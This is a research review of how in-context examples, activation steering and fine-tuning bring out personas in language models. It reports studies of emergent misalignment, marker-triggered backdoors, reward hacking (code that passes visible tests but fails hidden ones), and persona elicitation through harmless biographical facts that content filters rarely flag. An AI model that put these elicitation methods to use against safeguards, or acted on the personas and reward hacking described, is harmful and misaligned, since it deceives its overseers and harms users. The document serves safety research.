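Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, begin with the documents a model trains on. A short biography often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, while a recipe follows a different pattern. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out the document's pattern from its opening lines. Xie and colleagues call this hidden pattern a "concept".

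Now suppose a user types "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". Few real documents look like this, but the lines fit the biography pattern better than any other, so the model continues with "Polish". On this account, the model's probability for an output is an average over all the concepts it knows:

P(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

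By Bayes' theorem, a concept's probability given the prompt is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the prompt under that concept. As examples accumulate, the concept that explains them best gets nearly all the probability. The model uses the examples to select a rule it already had, rather than to learn a new one.

Prompts differ from training documents. A real biography would continue from "German" to "physicist" rather than to Gandhi, so the jump between examples is unlikely under every concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the right concept still becomes the most probable if each example carries more information about the concept than the jump can obscure. The weight of every other concept then shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Longer examples help because they add information without adding jumps.

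The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly and that this distribution included the right concept. The training documents must also come from hidden Markov models, simple random processes in which an unseen state determines what comes next. Xie and colleagues tested the idea by training small networks on 1,000 artificial documents generated by five such processes. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples, but not when the training data contained only one concept or when the prompts followed concepts absent from training.

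That last failure matters for personas because, if the account is right, context can make a character more likely only if the model already gives it some probability, whereas fine-tuning might create a new one. The account also doesn't specify how the layers carry out the inference, so it could be compatible with the gradient-descent accounts. In the artificial tests, LSTMs, which are recurrent networks without attention, even did better than transformers.

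### A formula for the learning curve

Suppose a model estimates which of two possible writers produced the librarian's messages. The friendly writer ends 90 per cent of messages warmly, and the formal writer ends 30 per cent warmly. The odds that the writer is the friendly one start at 1 to 100. The friendly writer is three times as likely to end a message warmly, so each warm ending triples those odds. After five warm endings, the odds are 243 to 100, and the model's probability that the next message will also end warmly has risen from 31 to 73 per cent.

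Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived the general version. Each hypothesis starts with a weight equal to its prior, ρ. Each example multiplies that weight by P, the probability that the hypothesis gives to the example, so after n examples the weight is ρPⁿ. The prediction for the next example is the average of the P values under these weights. With two hypotheses, and one further parameter K, this gives

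P(next example) = [ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn)]

where the plus sign marks the behaviour that the examples show and the minus sign marks the alternative.

- The priors ρ₊ and ρ₋ describe how likely each behaviour is before the model reads any examples.
- The per-example probabilities P₊ and P₋ describe how well each hypothesis predicts an example.
- The efficiency K describes how much one example counts. At K = 0.5, the model needs two examples to move as far as an ideal learner would with one.

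Arora and colleagues added K to the formula, rather than deriving it from Bayes' theorem, because real examples contain many tokens and some are more informative than others. They also simplified the derivation by treating all the examples as identical, so the formula describes average behaviour rather than the effect of a particular list.

The formula is easier to read in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two weights:

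log-odds after n examples = ln(ρ₊/ρ₋) + n × K ln(P₊/P₋)

This is a straight line. The priors set where it starts, and the other parameters set how much each example adds. Converting the line back into a probability gives an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which stays almost flat near zero, climbs steeply around even odds and then levels off.

### Four curves that fit about equally well

The main alternative is a power law, in which the error falls by the same percentage each time the number of examples doubles, whether from one to two or from 100 to 200. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) reports one such curve, in which the error falls by 5.9 per cent per doubling. Anil and colleagues (2024) fitted power laws to the effect of long lists of examples on language models.

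Arora and colleagues compared their formula with a power law and with two curves that, like theirs, level off at both ends. They first used small transformers trained on artificial data of the kind Xie and colleagues designed, then seven released Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 405 billion weights. The figures below show the typical gap between curve and data as a fraction of the average value, so lower is better.

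| Curve | Small models, fitted to all the data | Small models, predicting the last 95% from the first 5% | Released models, fitted to all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.1628 |
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.1675 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.1637 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.1599 |

The Bayesian formula is clearly ahead only in the middle column, which measures how well each formula predicts most of the curve from its beginning. That lead disappeared when the researchers fitted the curves to the first 10 per cent of the data instead of the first 5 per cent. The power law's average error across model sizes was then slightly lower (0.042 against 0.044).

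On the released models, most of the differences between the curves were not statistically significant. The errors also varied widely around their averages. On three personality questionnaires, every curve fitted Llama 3.1 8B with an error below 0.025, while on a test of harmful requests the errors for the smallest Gemma models were around 0.8 to 1.2, a very poor fit. The researchers fitted these curves to all the data, so the results don't show that a released model's response to the first few examples can be used to forecast its later behaviour.

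Arora and colleagues accept that the results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it, since curves with no Bayesian basis fit equally well. The advantage of their formula is that its parameters have a meaning, so one can fit it before and after training and see which parameters changed.

### What post-training changes

Arora and colleagues first applied supervised fine-tuning to the small models, each of which they had trained on five random processes. They fine-tuned each model on text from only one process, as a stand-in for training an assistant to favour one kind of behaviour. A small amount of fine-tuning mostly moved the prior towards the favoured process and left the model's knowledge of the other four largely intact. With more fine-tuning, the per-example probabilities for the other four fell as well. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the prior moved.

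The parameters became less trustworthy with heavier SFT. In the 16-layer model, the error of the Bayesian fit rose from 0.029 after the lightest SFT to 0.113 after the heaviest. The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one text in a pair to the other. DPO lowered the per-example probabilities even for the favoured process, so it didn't simply move the prior.

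They then compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, trained to continue text, and the instruction-tuned model that Meta released for use as an assistant. The instruction-tuned version had a lower prior for harmful answers and for the three unwanted personas in the questionnaires (psychopathic, narcissistic and Machiavellian), but it could still learn all of them from context. In general, a behaviour that post-training has suppressed can return if the context contains enough examples of it.

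Arora and colleagues' own parameters don't fully support their conclusion that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior" and leaves the model's knowledge of each behaviour alone. On the three personas, the efficiency K was 58 to 76 per cent lower in the instruction-tuned version, while the per-example probabilities had risen from about 0.6 to nearly 1. These two changes may partly cancel out, because the evidence from each example depends on K multiplied by ln(P₊/P₋), but parameters other than the prior clearly differed. The comparison also covers just one pair of models, and developers' post-training methods have changed a good deal since.

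### Context and steering on one scale

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested the idea of a movable prior using activation steering, the method mentioned earlier. They took the average difference between the model's internal vectors for answers that match a persona and for answers that don't. Adding this difference to the model's internal vectors pushes the model towards the persona, and subtracting it pushes the model away.

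They propose that context and steering both change the log-odds of a persona, and that the two effects add up:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the strength of the steering and a is its effect per unit. The constant b is the log of the prior odds. N is the number of examples, γ sets how strongly they count, and α sets how quickly their value declines. A sigmoid converts the log-odds into the probability of an answer that fits the persona.

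Steering counts as a change in the prior because it adds the same amount to a persona's log-odds regardless of the text. This follows if the model represents the persona as a direction among its internal vectors and the log-odds depend on how far a vector extends in that direction. Moving every vector one unit further in that direction then adds a constant to the log-odds.

The last term combines the Bayesian account with the power law. An ideal learner would gain the same amount from every consistent example. Earlier studies had found that each new example tends to add less than the one before, with the Nth contributing in proportion to N^(−α). The total therefore grows as N^(1−α), which is linear when α is 0, as for the ideal learner.

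Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, the three above and two kinds of moral nihilism. The context held between 0 and 128 answered questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", and every answer fitted the persona. They combined these contexts with a range of steering strengths and measured the probability that the model would answer the next question in character. On steering strengths left out of the fit, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98. The formula also predicts how many examples bring the persona to even odds:

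N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

These predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed crossing points.

The approach also worked on other models and tasks. Correlations for the probabilities were 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B, but only 0.87 for harmless traits that were likely from the start, such as an interest in science. The correlation for Llama-3.1-70B was 0.98, and it began to match the personas after only a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more. In a task where the context swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news, the correlation was 0.96, although the model needed far more examples.

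These are strong results for a formula with four fitted numbers. But the researchers held out steering strengths, not personas or longer contexts, so the main test was whether the formula could fill gaps in a grid mostly used to fit it. The formula also fits averages over many contexts better than individual responses. A "yes" on a questionnaire is very limited evidence of a persona, since a model could agree with a callous statement and still give the next user a kind answer.

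Steering amounts to a very simple weight change, because adding the same vector to a layer's output at every token has the same effect as changing that layer's bias. The experiment therefore suggests that such a change can make up for a shortage of examples, or cancel some of them out. Bigelow and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning by gradient descent, which usually changes much more than a bias.

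### A persona with odds of one in a million

Suppose a persona starts with odds of one in a million, which is −13.8 in natural log-odds, and each example adds 0.5 to the log-odds. It then takes 28 examples to reach even odds, since 13.8 divided by 0.5 is 27.6.

If the developer trains the model further and cuts the odds by another factor of a thousand, the starting log-odds fall by 6.9 to −20.7, and the persona needs 42 examples.

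| Examples in context | Probability of the persona, original odds | Probability after a thousandfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 10 | 0.015% | 0.000015% |
| 20 | 2.2% | 0.0022% |
| 28 | 55% | 0.12% |
| 36 | 98.5% | 6.2% |
| 42 | 99.9% | 57% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 98.6% |

The training makes a large difference in tests with an empty context, but a persistent user needs only 14 more examples to overcome it. Another thousandfold cut would add only another 14. In the same way, the prompt length in the theorem by Wolf and colleagues grows with the logarithm of the bad writer's rarity.

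The table also shows why a short test can mislead. With ten examples in the context, the persona in the middle column would appear about 15 times in 100,000 trials, and a tester could easily conclude that examples have no effect. Between 20 and 36 examples, the persona goes from rare to almost certain. The log-odds rise at the same rate throughout, and the change looks sudden only because a given rise in log-odds barely changes a probability that is close to zero.

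In the simplest version of the model, each ordinary assistant reply cancels out one reply in character, so 30 examples of the persona mixed with 10 ordinary replies would count as only 20. Bigelow and colleagues built this into their likelihood but tested only contexts in which every example fitted the persona, so it is unknown how well this describes a mixed conversation.

### Why examples don't simply add up

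The sum counts each example as a separate piece of evidence. If a user pastes the same message 28 times, an ideal reader who recognises the copies learns little after the first. A model may instead continue the repetition as a pattern, as happened with the alternating labels in Confavreux and colleagues' experiments. Near-copies, such as 28 slightly reworded complaints about the same late train, presumably fall between exact copies and separate pieces of evidence.

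In-context learning also differs from a sum in that it depends on the order of the examples. Xie and colleagues took sets of four examples and tried all 24 possible orders on one of their small transformers. Accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points between orders of the same set. The fitted curves average over many random orders, which hides this variation.

Diminishing returns can matter more than the prior. Suppose the first example still contributes 0.5 but α is 0.2, so the total grows as N^0.8. The one-in-a-million persona now needs 64 examples instead of 28, and the thousandfold cut raises this to 106. If α is 0.5, the figures are 764 and 1,718. These values of α are only illustrations, but they show that the same post-training could force a user to supply 14 more examples or almost a thousand more, depending on how quickly the contribution of each new example shrinks.

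The context window, the most text the model can read at once, limits the number of examples. If each example takes 100 tokens, a window of 8,000 tokens holds 80. With α at 0.2, that would be enough to bring out the original persona but not the suppressed one. Longer windows weaken this protection, though models don't always use the extra room well. Arora and colleagues found that many of their models got worse near the end of the window, and excluded the last tenth of it from their fits.

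Bigelow and colleagues found that very strong steering in either direction pushed the answers towards 50 per cent, even when the context contained many examples. At that point the model no longer seemed to be choosing between personas. Steering had no clear effect in one other model, phi-4-mini. The formula therefore works only for moderate steering, and only in models where the researchers could find a suitable direction.

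More examples sometimes worsen performance on ordinary tasks. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) tested randomly chosen examples and found that increasing their number from 128 to 1,024 lowered accuracy from 61.6 to 55.1 per cent on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 86.6 to 77.6 per cent on choosing the likely continuation of a passage. Accuracy rose from 38.2 to 52.7 per cent on translating requests to a digital assistant into code. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports that o3-mini, an OpenAI model, gained only about 1.8 per cent between 8 and 512 examples, and did worse with 512 than with 64. None of the four curves that Arora and colleagues fitted is designed to model a rise followed by a fall.

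### Does fine-tuning follow the same curve?

The argument that context is a kind of fine-tuning would be stronger if a behaviour grew with the number of examples in the same way whether the model read them or trained on them ("similar scaling"). No published study appears to have fitted both curves for the same persona or any other character trait. The available evidence comes from other tasks, and most of it suggests that the two curves have different shapes.

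Chlon and Huang come closest to measuring the benefits of reading examples and training on them on one scale. They gave a small transformer, with about 104,000 weights, up to 1,024 examples of a regression problem. One copy could read only the last 16 examples, and another trained on all of them. The benefit of reading stopped growing once the 16-example window was full. The benefit of training rose from 0.9 bits with 32 examples to 10.7 bits with 1,024, overtaking the benefit of reading at 256. When all the examples fitted in the window, every training schedule they tried made the predictions worse, and reading did better than training by 2.7 to 7.0 bits.

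On simple word tasks, the benefit of adding examples to a language model's prompt also levels off. Skianis and Likas found that going from 8 to 16 examples raised accuracy by 4.1 points, and going from 16 to 32 raised it by only 0.4. In the mathematics experiments by Hu and colleagues described earlier, the curves for prompting and training eventually moved in opposite directions.

Some findings suggest that fine-tuning and in-context learning resemble each other. In the small models that Arora and colleagues fine-tuned, the prior moved abruptly to the favoured process after a certain amount of training, much as a persona takes over after a certain number of examples. This would be expected if training, like examples, added steadily to the log-odds. But they measured only a few amounts of training and did not fit a curve to the change. A model's starting point also seems to matter for both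 fine-tuning and in-context learning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used models' internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how badly they would behave afterwards. The straight line that Mukherjee and colleagues found after fine-tuning relates a persona's rate in one subject to its rate in another, not to the number of examples.

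Even matching S-curves would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because four different formulas fitted the in-context data almost equally well. The horizontal axes also aren't really comparable. An example in a prompt is processed once, but an engineer can stretch or compress the fine-tuning curve by changing the size of the training steps or the number of times each example is repeated. A fair comparison would fix the training recipe in advance, use the same examples of one persona for both routes, and measure the log-odds on questions that the examples don't cover. It would also check whether lowering the persona's prior delays both curves by the same number of examples.

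## Characters brought out by context and by fine-tuning

Premise 2 is that context can bring out the same personas as a small amount of fine-tuning. Facts about one person test this better than a list of capital cities does, because they can change how a model answers questions the facts don't cover. Researchers have now given models such facts both in context and through fine-tuning.

### Ninety harmless facts about Hitler

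In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography. Each answer, such as Wagner for favourite composer, is harmless and doesn't identify him on its own. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the training set that added 3,000 ordinary examples. Only the biographical questions asked the model to put its answer between start and end markers. After training on this set, the model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well, but when a question asked for the markers, it answered as Hitler and gave harmful answers on other subjects too.

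Dubiński and colleagues trained new models on this data. When asked for the marked format, the models gave their name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time. On a standard set of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, 11 per cent of the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests. Researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when training on narrow bad data, such as the medical advice in the first section, makes a model behave badly on other subjects, but in this case even the training data was harmless.

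The trained model does not imitate Hitler very convincingly. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) found that it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. They conclude that it brings up Hitler and Nazi ideas in almost any context. They also asked various models 175 clear-cut questions, 20 times each, and counted how many incompatible positions each model took. Ordinary chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, while a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code averaged about 2.4. Fine-tuning on narrow data can therefore produce behavior that is less consistent than the word "persona" suggests.

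### The same kind of facts in a prompt

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, put up to 32 of these facts into a model's context without training it. They then asked five questions about the model's identity and five about its values, repeating each question 20 times in separate conversations. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether the answers about identity matched Hitler and scored the answers about values for alignment from 0 to 100.

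Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, identified itself as Hitler about half the time after six facts and nearly always after 15. GPT-4.1 followed a similar curve but levelled off at around 90 per cent. Llama's curve fits the log-odds formula of Bigelow and colleagues well. A character that starts at odds of one in a million, as in the earlier example, would reach even odds after six facts if each fact were ten times as likely to come from that character as from the default assistant.

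The post gives several figures for how far alignment fell as the number of facts rose:

| Model and questions | Alignment score |
|---|---|
| Llama, five main questions, as given in the summary | about 92 to 53 |
| Llama, at 32 facts, as given in the main results | 20 to 30 |
| Llama, 38 questions from the original fine-tuning paper | about 91 to 74 |
| Llama, only the emergent-misalignment questions among those 38 | about 91 to 68 |
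| GPT-4.1, at 32 facts | 70 to 80 |

Some of the differences arise because many of the 38 questions concern AI and society, where Hitler's views make little difference to the answer. But Llama's figure is 53 in the post's summary and 20 to 30 in its main results, and the post doesn't explain why. The safest reading is that alignment fell a long way in Llama and considerably less in GPT-4.1, even though both models usually gave Hitler's name.

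The effect extends beyond Hitler and these two models. In a follow-up paper, Kim, Berczi and Ududec tested nine personas on thirteen models and found that the models adopted the identity at least half the time after 3 to 10 biographical facts. The models fully adopted harmless characters with almost no misalignment. When the character was harmful, they expressed its typical views on unrelated questions up to 80 per cent of the time. Content filters flagged only 3 per cent of the inputs that contained biographical facts, compared with 24 to 33 per cent of those that asked for the same character directly. This is a problem for closed services because reading and filtering the text is one of their main remaining defences.

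A model that is slow to adopt one character may readily adopt another. Berczi and colleagues also tried examples based on the *Terminator* films, in which the robot is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. GPT-4.1 had been less prone than Llama to adopt Hitler's views, but when the question mentioned 1984, it gave evil answers 44 per cent of the time after a single example and 70 to 79 per cent after more. Llama reached only about 30 per cent after 32 examples. When the question mentioned 1995, both models stayed at roughly 2 to 8 per cent. Examples based on American presidents worked moderately well on Llama, with 40 to 60 per cent of its answers related to a president after 32 examples.

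### Three sets of examples that worked only in training

Three other datasets from the fine-tuning paper, consisting of names of birds, German cities and Israeli dishes, had essentially no effect in context, even with 90 examples. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on these datasets, the models' behaviour changed more broadly. After training on outdated bird names, for instance, a model answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

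Berczi and colleagues suggest that context can bring out a character only if the character is coherent and the model already knows it well from its original training. Facts about Hitler's birthplace, habits and favourite music all point to one heavily documented man. A list of old bird names fits a Victorian naturalist, but it fits a modern model answering questions about such names at least as well. The second explanation doesn't imply that the model should answer questions on other subjects, such as inventions, any differently.

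On this account, it is less clear why fine-tuning does work. One possibility is that training repeats the examples many times and rewards any change to the weights that makes the old names more likely, including a general shift towards the nineteenth century. A model that reads the list once in context can continue it without such a shift. Nobody has tested this explanation, and a longer list or different wording might still work in context. For now, these three datasets are the clearest examples of a broad change that fine-tuning can produce and context apparently can't.

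### Tags, and evidence against a character

Context can also tie a character to a trigger, as fine-tuning did with the start and end markers. Berczi and colleagues mixed Hitler facts with the markers and an equal number of ordinary answers without them, such as one explaining that an AI has no birthplace. When the next question had the markers, the model answered as Hitler nearly every time. Without them, it stayed closer to the usual assistant. Moving the markers to the ordinary answers reversed the pattern, so the markers controlled which character appeared.

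The researchers then tested whether context could undo fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts without markers and saved it after each epoch (one full pass through the training data). They filled its context with answers that contradicted the character. In one example, the assistant is asked about glasses and replies that it doesn't wear any because it has no body.

| | After two epochs | After five epochs |
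|---|---|---|
| Identified as Hitler before the counter-evidence | 71% | 99% |
| Share of lost alignment that the counter-evidence recovered | 68% | 14% |

This is roughly what one would expect if training and context push on the same scale. In log-odds, 71 per cent is only about 0.9 above even, while 99 per cent is 4.6 above, so offsetting the latter takes much more counter-evidence. Another possible explanation is that by the fifth epoch, training had changed the model in ways that don't amount to a simple shift in its starting odds. Counterexamples also didn't always reduce the Hitler answers. In models from the first two epochs, the first four to eight made them more common. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format resembled the training data and so brought out the character before the content of the answers could counteract it.

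Counterexamples in the wrong format can even make the character appear more often. The researchers also trained a model to take on the Hitler persona only when the markers were present, and it did so 60 per cent of the time. Counterexamples with the markers cut this to zero, but counterexamples without them raised it to 72 per cent. A conversation full of harmless replies may therefore give no protection against a character that fine-tuning has tied to a particular format. It's an open question how often this happens outside such experiments.

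### Four ways to be Voldemort

A model can give a villain's name as its own and still refuse to help with anything villainous. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures identity and conduct separately. Persona-Adoption Depth (PAD) measures how consistently the model claims to be the character, including after a request to drop any role it may be playing. Value Drift (VD) measures changes in conduct, mostly whether the model stops refusing harmful requests and gives misaligned answers to moral questions. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and combine the results of a fixed set of prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

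Four methods brought out Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in GPT-4.1. All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort or as Tom Riddle, his original name. The last column of the table describes how each one answered when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists.

| Method | PAD | VD | Answer about journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 facts in context | 0.48 | 0.09 | Refused |
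| Fine-tuning on facts, with a trigger | 0.59 | 0.09 | Suggested repressive laws and criminal charges |
| Fine-tuning on facts, no trigger | 0.72 | 0.41 | Suggested finding compromising material |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 | Suggested discrediting them, in Voldemort's voice |

The system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, was only a couple of sentences long and told the model that it was Voldemort and should answer every question in character. For both Voldemort and Stalin, prompting matched or exceeded fine-tuning on every measure of identity, although fine-tuning produced more drift on a few measures of conduct.

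This is an impressive result for prompting, but the prompted and fine-tuned models weren't given the same material. The system prompt names the character and tells the model to play it, while the fine-tuned models had to work out the character from facts. In the fairer comparison, between facts in context and facts in training, fine-tuning without a trigger produced a deeper character and more than four times as much value drift. In GPT-4.1 at least, facts in context changed the name the model gave itself much more than its behavior.

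The wording of the system prompt also mattered. Four versions that told the model to stay in character scored between 0.56 and 0.66 on VD. "You are Lord Voldemort." alone still scored 0.85 on PAD but only 0.18 on VD, so most of the change in behavior came from the instruction to stay in character.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was much harder to shift into another character. Facts in context barely affected it. With the Voldemort system prompt, it scored 0.35 on PAD, compared with 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B. It rarely refused questions about its identity and mostly kept answering as the assistant. Berczi and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's character and safety training is responsible, which is plausible, but they had no way to test it.

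A model can also adopt a character deeply without becoming harmful. As Marie Curie, the models scored high on PAD and close to zero on VD. Spiral, a mystical character that a short piece of text can bring out in GPT-4o, scored 0.81 on PAD, but the model refused all 40 harmful requests. Another character, Thor, had appeared in models that the UK AI Security Institute trained to exploit flaws in their tests. The researchers brought Thor back with a system prompt that told the model to ignore ethical constraints. The model gave its name as Thor eight times out of eight, but also refused all 40 requests.

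No combination of model, character and method produced high levels of value drift without the model also adopting the character's identity. But nearly all the combinations were designed to bring out a named character. Models trained on bad medical advice have no named character to adopt, so the pattern may not extend to emergent misalignment in general.

The measurements are rough, since most combinations had only eight samples per prompt (the four versions of Voldemort had 32) and the error estimates leave out differences between training runs. GPT-4.1 was also both a subject and the judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the four Voldemorts instead, the identity scores hardly changed and the system prompt's VD fell slightly, from 0.64 to 0.58.

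The wording of the test questions had a much larger effect. The Voldemort model appeared to justify its knowledge in character 94 per cent of the time with a leading question, but only 55 per cent with an open one. On another item, a result of 80 per cent disappeared. The researchers used the open versions for their main scores. A reader of the post doubted the finding about system prompts, citing earlier research in which trained characters held up much better than prompted ones against adversarial prompts.

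### How far a trained character spreads

If prompts and training bring out the same character, it should spread to other subjects in the same way in both cases. Several studies from the second half of 2026 measured this spread after fine-tuning, and one of them compared it with prompting.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned six models of 14 to 32 billion weights on insecure code or on bad advice about medicine, money or sport. They asked the models 822 questions that real users had put to chatbots. For each question, they measured how close the original model's internal vectors were to its average vector for the training questions. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. A tester could therefore partly predict the harm before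 training.

They ran the same analysis on models that hadn't been fine-tuned but had either a system prompt telling them to be evil or eight examples of evil answers in their context. Averaged over four models, the results were:

| Method | Average harmfulness (0 to 100) | Correlation between distance and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| Evil system prompt | 49.9 | −0.08 |
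| Eight evil examples in context | 17.5 | +0.43 |

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona, but the comparison behind this conclusion is weaker than it looks. They measured each question's distance from the insecure code, whereas the eight examples in context were answers to general questions, unrelated to code. There is no reason to expect harm from those examples to fade with distance from code that was not in the context. A fair test would put the insecure code in the context, or measure distance from the eight examples. The averages also obscure large differences between models. In Olmo, the evil system prompt produced a correlation of −0.66, almost the same as fine-tuning did.

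Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning draws on characters already in the model. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of harmful data draws on the same small set of internal directions, which exist before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4 per cent. If the character is already in the model, context might also be able to bring it out.

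But Li and colleagues found that the relevant directions can depend on the training data. In one model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 is identical), while those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). When the researchers tried to use the insecure-code direction to cancel the effect of the medical training, misalignment rose from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent. The two studies haven't been reconciled, and they may be measuring partly different things.

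The form of the training data also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as requests for advice or as code, and the code produced about half as much misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on documents written by people didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on those documents did. Training data that looks harmless can also have broad effects. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned a model on 200 dry economics questions whose answers leaned left or right, and its political views shifted on subjects far from economics.

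Mukherjee and colleagues, who fitted a straight line relating unsafe medical advice to unsafe advice about home repairs, found that the amount of spread also depends on the trait. Models trained to be sycophantic on legal questions were about equally sycophantic on other subjects, while unsafe advice weakened more as it spread. In most cases the researchers could also predict the behaviour of a model they had left out when fitting the line, much more accurately for sycophancy than for unsafe advice. No equivalent line exists for characters that come from a prompt, so it isn't known whether those would spread to the same degree.

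### The context during training

Companies often fine-tune a model with a fixed system prompt, and one might hope that what the model learns will appear only with that prompt. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* by training 120 versions of two small models with 15 different system prompts. They taught the models four habits, including mentioning goblins, and measured how often each habit appeared with the training prompt and with other prompts.

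How widely a trained habit spread depended on how close the training prompt was to the default assistant. A habit that Zhao and colleagues taught a model with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while one taught with a prompt for a more unusual character tended to stay with that character. The distance between a prompt's internal vectors and the default ones, measured before fine-tuning, correlated with how narrowly the habit spread (0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other).

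They explain this with a hierarchy in which a shared default persona influences all the others, so changing the default affects every character, while changing one unusual character has little effect on the others. To test this, they first trained a model with a "playful mentor" prompt to answer as the default assistant would. They then used the same prompt to teach it reward hacking, meaning writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. Reward hacking was 18.5 points more common with the training prompt than with other prompts when they skipped the first step, but the difference vanished when they included it.

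The same idea offers a way to limit the spread. During fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues penalised any change in how the model answered without a system prompt. This kept most of the goblins in place:

| Qwen3-4B, trained as "a helpful assistant" | With the training prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Goblins, ordinary fine-tuning | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Goblins, with the penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
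| Reward hacking, ordinary fine-tuning | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Reward hacking, with the penalty | 74.2% | 10.7% |

Their preliminary test is one of the few to compare prompting and training directly on harmful conduct. Qwen3-4B originally accepted none of the harmful requests they gave it. A malicious system prompt raised this to 76.1 per cent, and fine-tuning raised it to 100 per cent. A system prompt instructing the fine-tuned model to refuse lowered its rate to 26.2 per cent. In this small model, context could bring out or suppress most of the behaviour, but it couldn't fully override the training in either direction.

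Confining a character to one context doesn't remove it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data again, this time with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This method, called inoculation prompting, is meant to give the model another explanation for the strange answers, so that it doesn't learn them as its own. It seemed to work in nine of ten models, which rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt. When the researchers restored the prompt, the models claimed to be Hitler nearly every time.

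Some other prompts had a similar effect, including "Never adopt any unexpected characters", an instruction to do the opposite. The results varied widely between training runs, and a second inoculation prompt left a much narrower trigger. Mixing bad data with good data also left triggers. When 20 per cent of the recipes in a training set were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest were normal, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

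*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a similar result with fiction. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. In other stories, helpful and dismissive characters had different verbal habits, and the model mostly used the helpful characters' habits. It had learned both sets, however, and a system prompt that made it dismissive brought out the dismissive characters' habits instead.

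This danger differs from the one in the original counter-argument, which supposes that text can have the same effect as fine-tuning. The company's own fine-tuning creates the character and a user's text only brings it out, and closing the weights prevents neither. The user doesn't need to know the trigger exists, and the examples of rudeness and fishing trips suggest it can be quite ordinary. However, Zhao and colleagues note that they tested only fixed system prompts and don't know whether their findings apply to contexts that build up over a conversation or come from a document.

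### Which characters each route reaches

The evidence that context and fine-tuning bring out the same character is best for famous people and fictional characters. Berczi and colleagues tried both methods only on GPT-4.1, which identified as Hitler, Voldemort or Stalin whether the facts were in its context or its fine-tuning data. Both methods can probably also bring out many other characters that appear often in the training data. The results match much more closely in identity than in conduct, since GPT-4.1 mostly kept its usual values when the facts were in context. Llama 3.3 70B's values changed far more, but the researchers didn't fine-tune it for comparison.

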